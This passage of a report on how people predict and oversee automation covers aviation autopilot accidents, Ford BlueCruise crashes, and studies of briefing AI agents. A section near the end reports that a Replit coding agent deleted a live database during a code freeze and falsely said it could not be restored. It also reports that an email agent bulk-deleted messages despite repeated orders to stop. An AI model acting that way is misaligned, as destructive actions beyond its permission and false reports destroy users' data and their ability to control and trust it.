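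Approval logs are similarly ambiguous. A programmer who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. The log doesn't show whether he clicked from habit, which is the worst case for predictability, or knew exactly which command was coming and needed to see only its first word, which is the best.

A company could separate them by occasionally asking users, before displaying a command, what they expect the agent to do. It would have to ask rarely, because users who expect the question will pay more attention than usual, and because extra questions add to the burden on someone who already gets a hundred prompts a day.

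## Interviews, workplace studies and surveys

Interviews and surveys can record what users expected, as well as surprises and worries that logs and other recordings would miss. However, people can be wrong about how well they understand a machine.

### Pilots after a year on the aircraft

The Boeing 757 crews in Wiener's study had reservations about safety and mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Woods, in an overview of the field that includes Sarter's studies, gives one reason why workload may not fall. He calls much new technology "clumsy" because it tends to add demands when people are already busiest.

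Wiener (1999), in *Transition to Glass*, later followed pilots as they moved to aircraft with electronic displays, known as glass cockpits. At one airline, 150 volunteer pilots who were about to train on the 757 filled in questionnaires on the first day of training, three to four months after it, and after 12 to 14 months of flying the aircraft. Repeated questionnaires can show how pilots' views change with experience, whereas a single survey can only compare newer pilots with more experienced ones, who may differ in other ways.

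The aviation journalist David Learmount reports that most pilots told a US government review team that they learned to handle automation mainly on the job, and that becoming competent took about a year of airline flying. Yet many 757 pilots still reported surprises after more than a year on the aircraft, so pilots can evidently become competent with a system they still can't fully predict. Learmount also reports considerable evidence that pilots often have a poor understanding of exactly what the automation does.

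The surprises that pilots described to Sarter and Woods are a poor guide to how common each problem was, because most of those who received the questionnaire didn't reply. For example, 25 of the reports concerned the computer's descent path. If each came from a different pilot, the share of recipients with this problem could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if none of the 752 pilots who didn't reply had it, to 88 per cent, if all of them did.

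The Flight Safety Foundation published Wiener's 1999 report together with one based on a survey of 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region. With a random sample of that size, researchers could estimate to within about 3 percentage points the share of pilots who say they understand a mode, but not how many could predict what the mode does next.

### What a driver survey can measure

Surveys of drivers have the same weakness, and the wording of the questions matters greatly. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems, including driver-assistance systems. Some of the studies tested what people knew about one system, while others explored their beliefs about a whole class of systems.

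A driver may know that cars on sale today can't drive themselves everywhere but wrongly expect her own car to steer round the next bend, so she could do well on one kind of question and badly on the other. She may also know how the system behaves without knowing how it works, or think of it by analogy, as a kind of co-pilot. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models, especially in research on driver assistance. Two surveys of similar drivers can therefore report different levels of understanding.

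Suppose that a survey asks 100 drivers of a Level 2 car whether they know when it will stop steering. It then shows them film clips of the road ahead and asks what the car will do. (These figures are invented.)

| | Predicts correctly | Predicts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Says she knows | 42 | 28 |
| Says she doesn't know | 12 | 18 |

In the survey, 70 per cent of drivers say they understand the system, but only 54 per cent can predict what it will do, so the first question alone would have overstated their understanding. The drivers' own judgements are still somewhat informative, because 60 per cent of those who say they understand predict correctly, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. But 28 of the 46 drivers who predict wrongly are sure that they understand, and these drivers are the least likely to be watching when the car stops steering without asking them to take over.

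### Briefing an AI and briefing a colleague

Before an AI starts several months of work, the person assigning it has to write a brief setting out much of what they expect. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such briefs to study people's mental models. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, Google DeepMind, all with extensive experience of AI tools. Each participant chose a long project and wrote one brief for a human colleague and one for an AI, spending 20 minutes on each. The order varied between participants, who then explained the differences between their briefs in an interview.

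Participants' briefs averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for a colleague. They gave the colleague a "compass", meaning a goal and the freedom to choose how to reach it. They gave the AI "railway tracks", with all 16 participants prescribing what it should produce and half telling it which sources to use.

One participant, who was planning a home renovation, listed the city departments and even the kinds of social media posts that the AI should consult, but said he would expect a person he hired to know where to go. Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple. Participants assumed that hiring and working together had already established common ground with a colleague, but they tried to supply all of it to the AI in writing.

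### An AI that "steamrolls"

Some participants expected an AI to carry on to a finished product even when the instructions were ambiguous or rested on a mistake, where a good colleague would stop and ask. One assumed that it would "steamroll right ahead", and another expected it to choose one direction and "go all in on it". They thought that developers had trained the AI to follow instructions, so by default it would make its best attempt without pausing, even if it could recognise its own uncertainty.

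About half of the participants wrote checkpoints into the AI's brief to catch a wrong turn before the AI had built much on it. Some also wanted to slow the AI down so that they could keep up. One participant found that a list of instructions for an AI had an intimidating "finality", and added several points at which it had to wait for her approval.

These checkpoints are requests to transfer authority that the person has arranged in advance, and some are much easier to predict than others. One participant asked for an updated progress document every 24 hours, so he knew when to expect it. Another told the AI to get her approval for its search criteria before it searched the literature. She would know why it had stopped, but might not know in advance when it would. A third asked the AI to contact him whenever it was uncertain, so the timing depended on the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty,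 which he couldn't see. If participants were right that an AI tends to continue when it is unsure, this last type of checkpoint is also the most likely to fail.

The participants may have been partly wrong about that, since Anthropic's records show Claude Code asking more questions on harder tasks. They drew on experience with models available in 2025, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, and other agents may behave differently.

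Nobody gave the briefs to an AI, so the study can't show whether it would have pushed ahead regardless or whether the extra instructions would have helped. Some evidence from coding agents is discouraging. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files describing a project's context made agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful. The participants were also unusual in that they were used to writing specifications, and several treated an AI's time as free, probably because their employer paid for it.

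Participants wanted the AI to question a plan before starting, as a good colleague would, but they also liked being able to give it blunt orders and thousands of files without seeming rude. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI could first do a miniature version of the whole job. In a literature review of only a few papers, for example, the user might discover that the AI can't open an important library, and she could then name some alternatives. She would see how the AI deals with an obstacle instead of imagining every obstacle beforehand. The researchers have not built or tested this approach.

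### Goals that stay on file

Even a good brief goes out of date as the work changes. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research examined this in two teams and in their own group, all of which worked partly through agents and shared files.

| Setting | People | Period in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific team working with biological data | 4 members | March to June | Two group and four individual interviews, five observed working sessions, selected chats with an AI |
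| Machine-learning research team | 7 members | February to June | A workshop, seven interviews, a follow-up survey |
| The "Assembly", the researchers' own shared repository | The researchers | March to October | Their reflections, meeting transcripts, files and the record of changes to them |

The Assembly held the group's goals, specifications and meeting transcripts, and instructions for its agents. The agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but the researchers often developed their ideas in meetings or while revising a draft, and the goal files did not change. Much of the newer thinking was in the 186 transcripts. The shared record did not include conversations between individual researchers and agents. An agent could therefore follow a written goal exactly even though the group had moved on from it.

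For one meeting with an engineering stakeholder, the group recorded that it wanted to demonstrate its technology and explore working together. One agent helped turn this goal into a plan, and another could turn the plan into a presentation. The goal was a sound basis for that work at the time, but soon after the meeting it was only a historical record, even though the file had not changed. Someone who had attended the meeting would know this, but an agent asked to prepare the next presentation would need to be told.

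### Three answers to one question

The scientific team had found a way to bring out disagreements before an agent wrote any code. The agent asked them structured questions about the analysis, one at a time, in a process they called a question loop. They often gathered round the screen and worked out the answers together. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question.

Here the agent's questions helped people establish common ground with one another. Language models often ask too few questions by default, but this team had made questioning a fixed stage of its work. Members knew the questions would come before the analysis, even if they couldn't predict each one.

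The members left with a better understanding of the work and of each other, but what they agreed did not always reach the agent. The software assumed a single user, so one person typed while the others talked, and some of their objections and side decisions never made it into the prompt or the specification.

Handoffs between members lost information in a similar way. The team included specialists in biology, statistics and computing, and sometimes more than one had to check an agent's output. When they passed on code or an analysis, the recipient could see what it did but often not why. A statistician might find that the code excluded a group of samples and be unable to tell whether a biologist had asked for this or the agent had decided it. Team members improvised explanations across disciplines, and sometimes the original intention got lost.

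The machine-learning team relied on regular meetings, setting objectives every quarter and planning work in two-week periods. Between meetings, members believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of its priorities or of what would count as success. They often didn't notice these differences until they next met. They also reported that agents produced more code and analysis than any one person could follow, which widened the differences.

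Team members can differ about their goal without self-report revealing it. If a researcher had asked these members between meetings whether they shared a goal, they would probably all have said yes. To detect the difference, she would have had to ask each of them separately what they would do next, or which of two results they would count as success.

### Coordination continuity

Lindley and colleagues use "coordination continuity" to mean the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work progresses. They distinguish a written record, such as a goal or plan, from its current status. A goal may be out of date, and some members may accept a plan that others oppose. People and agents need ways to check and change this status, such as asking for clarification or recording why the group made a decision.

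Lindley and colleagues describe how a team builds a shared basis for action, acts on it, drifts apart and then rebuilds it. Drift is not always harmful, since people with different expertise can usefully disagree. It matters most when someone is about to act on a record whose status is uncertain, and when a mistake would be hard to undo or spread to other people's work. They call these consequential moments and propose that systems ask for human attention when they occur. Handoffs are among their clearest examples.

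Suppose a coding agent's rule for deleting unused files comes from a plan the programmer wrote in March. Before deleting a folder, the agent could show him the rule and its date, list what has changed since then, and ask whether the rule still holds. This would be more useful than asking "Delete this folder?" because he could compare the rule with what he wants now. But he may find it harder to predict when the agent will ask, since he would have to guess when it will judge a plan to be out of date, whereas he can learn that an agent asks before every deletion.

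Lindley and colleagues say that the idea is untested. They used the three cases to help develop it, and nobody has yet tried it with a new team. Their samples were small, and in one case they studied themselves. They also used AI tools to help analyse the interviews and prompt some of their own reflections, which may have influenced the themes they found. The cases do show that the problem occurs, and the three conflicting answers are hard to explain any other way. Finding out how often it occurs, and whether a prompt at the right moment would prevent it, would require comparing teams with and without such prompts.

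### What the studies rarely follow

Another 2026 review, a scoping review by Bodamer and colleagues, maps what researchers have studied about users' mental models of AI and how they studied it. According to Lindley and colleagues, the review confirms that definitions and methods vary widely, and it calls for more attention to context and for studies that follow people over time. In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) make the similar complaint that research has concentrated on the design of the AI and has generally treated the person as fixed.

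The briefing study has both gaps. Its participants wrote for an imagined AI in a one-hour session, so it didn't capture the setting in which they would use the agent or what they would learn from using it. Petridis and colleagues suspect that people would move from detailed instructions towards general direction as an AI earned their trust. That is plausible, but fewer instructions would not by themselves show that a user can now predict the AI. She might write less because nothing has gone wrong lately and she has stopped thinking about what could.

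Interviews alone would not show whether a user understands an AI agent or only believes she does, since she might sincerely say she understands it in either case. Researchers could return to the same users every few months, ask them to predict where the agent will stop and what it will ask on a few real tasks, and then compare those predictions with what the agent does. Wiener used questionnaires to follow pilots through their first year on a new aircraft, and a prediction test at each stage would have shown whether their understanding grew along with their confidence.

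## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators can often compare a second-by-second recording of what a machine did with what its users say they expected, but only after something has gone wrong.

### An autopilot at its limit

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours after leaving Taipei, when its outer right engine lost thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

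Uneven thrust turns and rolls an aircraft towards the weaker side. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot couldn't move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel left instead. It could turn the wheel no more than about 23 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left |
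| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Until about 10:14, the instrument showing bank gave the captain little cause for concern. According to the NTSB, only the falling airspeed and the turning control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. He did not regularly check the wheel, and his hands were not on it.

The captain thought he had a speed problem and used the autopilot to lower the nose. At 10:14:50 he disconnected it to lower the nose faster, without realising how far the aircraft had banked. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

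During the fall, the crew's beliefs differed even more from the instrument readings. The pilots saw the horizon line on their attitude displays turn vertical and concluded that the displays had failed. The NTSB found no support for this. The displays had probably been correct, but the crew didn't believe them because they had no idea how the aircraft could have got into such a position. The flight engineer thought that the other three engines had stopped, but the NTSB concluded that this was wrong.

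The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Klein and colleagues warned about this kind of silent compensation. An alert at 80 per cent of the autopilot's range would have sounded by 10:13:10, while the aircraft was still almost level and at least 100 seconds before the captain took over.

The NTSB did not propose such an alert or make any other new recommendations, though it urged the US aviation regulator to finish a crew coordination training programme it had previously requested. It named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot contributing. Boeing's training manual called for pilots to trim the rudder and disengage the autopilot after an engine failure, which would have returned the captain to manual control. Unlike an alert, though, this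 procedure depends on the pilot remembering it while he is busy with the engine.

### A handover without a reliable airspeed

The crew of Air France Flight 447 suddenly got control back from the autopilot. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections.

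The co-pilots therefore had to fly by hand just as they lost an instrument they needed to do it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It left its normal range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

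The aircraft's stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011). Yet the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said that the co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012). BEA also found that the co-pilots had not connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it.

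Other indications may have made the warning harder to believe. The cockpit did not correctly show the pilots the angle at which the wings met the air, which determines whether an aircraft stalls. The flight director, a display that shows pilots where to steer, may have been showing commands to raise the nose when they needed to lower it. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that BEA's investigators thought the pilot might have followed them. This part of the explanation is less certain than the rest because the flight recorder did not capture what the flight director showed, so the investigators had to infer it from other data.

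The BEA's final report made 25 new recommendations, including better training and cockpit design. One was to review the flight director so that, when a stall warning sounds, it either switches off or shows appropriate commands (Agarwal). Switching it off would give the pilots less information but remove a possible contradiction when they have no time to resolve one. The investigation had earlier recommended more training in flying by hand. Training and displays address different parts of the problem, because a pilot who can fly well at high altitude still has to know which indication to believe.

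### What HOLD meant

The crew of Asiana Flight 214 misunderstood what a working system would do. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 descended too low on approach to San Francisco and struck a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The crew had begun the approach too high. While trying to correct this, they left the autothrottle, which sets engine power, in a mode that would not correct the speed (Code7700). This mode, called HOLD, leaves the thrust levers where they are. The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB* (2014) reports that the pilots had selected it unintentionally and were confused about whether the system was still maintaining their airspeed.

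A pilot cannot tell from the word HOLD on the cockpit's mode label whether the system is holding the speed or the levers, and may wrongly assume that the autothrottle is controlling thrust. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, pilots made the opposite mistake and did not realise that the autothrottle was still controlling thrust. In both cases, pilots needed to know whether they or the autothrottle had authority over the engines, and they could work this out from the mode label only if they remembered exactly what the mode did.

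Asiana argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain the proper speed even in HOLD (GBH, 2014). The NTSB listed the crew's management of the descent and their poor monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes. It also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which made such mistakes more likely (NTSB). Asiana and the NTSB differed over whether designers should remove the HOLD exception or pilots should learn it.

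The investigation led to 27 recommendations (AIN's *Asiana 214*), including better training on the 777's automation, more practice in flying by hand, and a review of how regulators certify such designs. The NTSB also wanted an alert for aircraft that are flying too low and too slowly for their circumstances (ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*). Such an alert could help a crew that has misunderstood any mode, because it responds to what the aircraft is doing, even if the crew hasn't noticed the misunderstanding.

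### Two-fifths of a second

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph while running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The NTSB reported on both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each crash, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

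The first crash happened at night in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, and the car in front of the Ford swerved around it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

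Throughout those five seconds, the camera system that monitors the driver classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The system alerts a driver only after he has looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds would see the road 4 per cent of the time and never get an alert. At the Ford's speed, he would travel about 160 metres between glances.

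The NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too heavily on the car. He also had little chance of learning that, above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that have been stationary since the sensors first detected them. Ford chose this design to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual doesn't mention this limit. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect automatic emergency braking of that generation to reach the confidence level needed to brake in such conditions. The driver therefore probably expected too much of the car, and its monitoring system registered him as more attentive than he was.

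In ten minutes of data from earlier in the trip, ending about five and a half minutes before the crash, BlueCruise twice switched out of hands-free mode and prompted the driver to put his hands on the wheel. Both times the car detected his hands within two seconds. BlueCruise gave no prompt as the car approached the Honda.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

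The NTSB asked Ford to make the system add up short glances away from the road and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone. It also wanted tighter limits on speeding, and it wanted emergency braking, which drivers could switch off, to stay on whenever BlueCruise is running. These changes would make the car's estimate of the driver's attention more accurate and reduce the harm when that estimate is wrong, but they would not by themselves teach drivers what the cruise control does not respond to.

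### Agents told to ask first

In two incidents with language-model agents, the user had told the agent to check before acting. The public accounts come mainly from the users' own posts and, in one case, the company's response, and they are much less detailed than an NTSB report.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building a program with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and the agent had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist (2025)). The agent deleted his live database anyway, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data (Fortune (2025)).

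Lemkin believed the freeze had taken away the agent's authority to change anything, but it was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With this separation, the safety of a user's live data no longer depends on the agent following an instruction. The company also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

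The agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Like other reasons models give for their actions, this explanation is poor evidence of why it deleted the data. The agent's false claim that the data could not be restored is a better reason for caution, because a user who believed it might not have tried to recover the data.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages in bulk. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, and sent two more orders to stop by 6:03. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

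According to Yue, the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit what the model can process, and her instruction was lost. She still took it to be common ground, but the agent no longer had it. Nothing in her posts suggests that the agent told her about the loss.

The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox (Goldman (2026)). Yue called trusting it a "rookie mistake". The test was good evidence about small inboxes, but it couldn't reveal a failure that depended on size. Part of the cause remains unclear. Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

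The agent's display showed each command as it ran, and one command included a comment about deleting everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue could see what the agent was doing and what it would do next, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. Better transparency would have helped her little without more directability, such as a stop button that works outside the conversation. A setting that denied the agent permission to delete would have stayed in force after the compaction.

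### Flights that nobody investigates

The China Airlines 747 had lost thrust in the same engine on two flights earlier that week, and both crews restarted it and landed safely. The NTSB mentions these earlier incidents only because it was investigating the third flight. For most accidents, nobody knows how many similar events ended well, so a factor's appearance in many accidents doesn't show that it is dangerous.

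In an invented example, 1,000 engine failures lead to 10 accidents, and the crew had left the autopilot on in 8 of those accidents. To judge whether leaving it on is risky, we need to know how many of the 990 crews that avoided an accident also left it on.

| Crews who leave the autopilot on | Accident rate with it on | Accident rate with it off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
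| 95% | 0.8% | 4.0% |

Investigators who saw only the ten accidents could reasonably blame the autopilot in every row, but the autopilot made accidents more likely only in the first row.

Hindsight is another problem. An investigator who knows that the 747 rolled over will look at the control wheel, but the captain also had a failed engine, a falling airspeed and a large panel of instruments to watch. Even his account of what he noticed is uncertain. The voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes and had recorded over the accident, so the NTSB had to rely on interviews. The captain remembered exceeding the aircraft's maximum speed twice, but the reliable data from the flight recorder showed that he had not.

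Most accidents also have several causes, and investigators have to judge which ones to name. The NTSB listed crew fatigue as a contributing factor in the Asiana crash. It considered fatigue in the China Airlines case too, because the accident happened hours after the captain's usual bedtime, but decided that distraction and over-reliance explained his actions. In San Antonio, it listed the driver's distraction, the car's failure to detect the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver being drunk. The crash might not have happened if any one of these had been absent, so we cannot tell from this crash how much a better driver monitor would have helped.

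The records of the agent incidents are weaker still. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a public incident monitor entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin wrote that restoring the data had worked (LatestLY). Goldman reports that OpenClaw deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete her emails.

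Even cars' records can have gaps. The module in the San Antonio Ford that should have recorded what its sensors detected stored nothing about the crash, and Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB has asked the US road-safety regulator to require new cars with such systems to record when the automation is on and what alerts it gives. Ford already collects second-by-second data from some cars on the highways where BlueCruise works hands-free, including alerts to drivers to put their hands on the wheel. With data from enough trips, researchers could count the requests that drivers answered without incident, as the San Antonio driver did twice on the evening of the crash.
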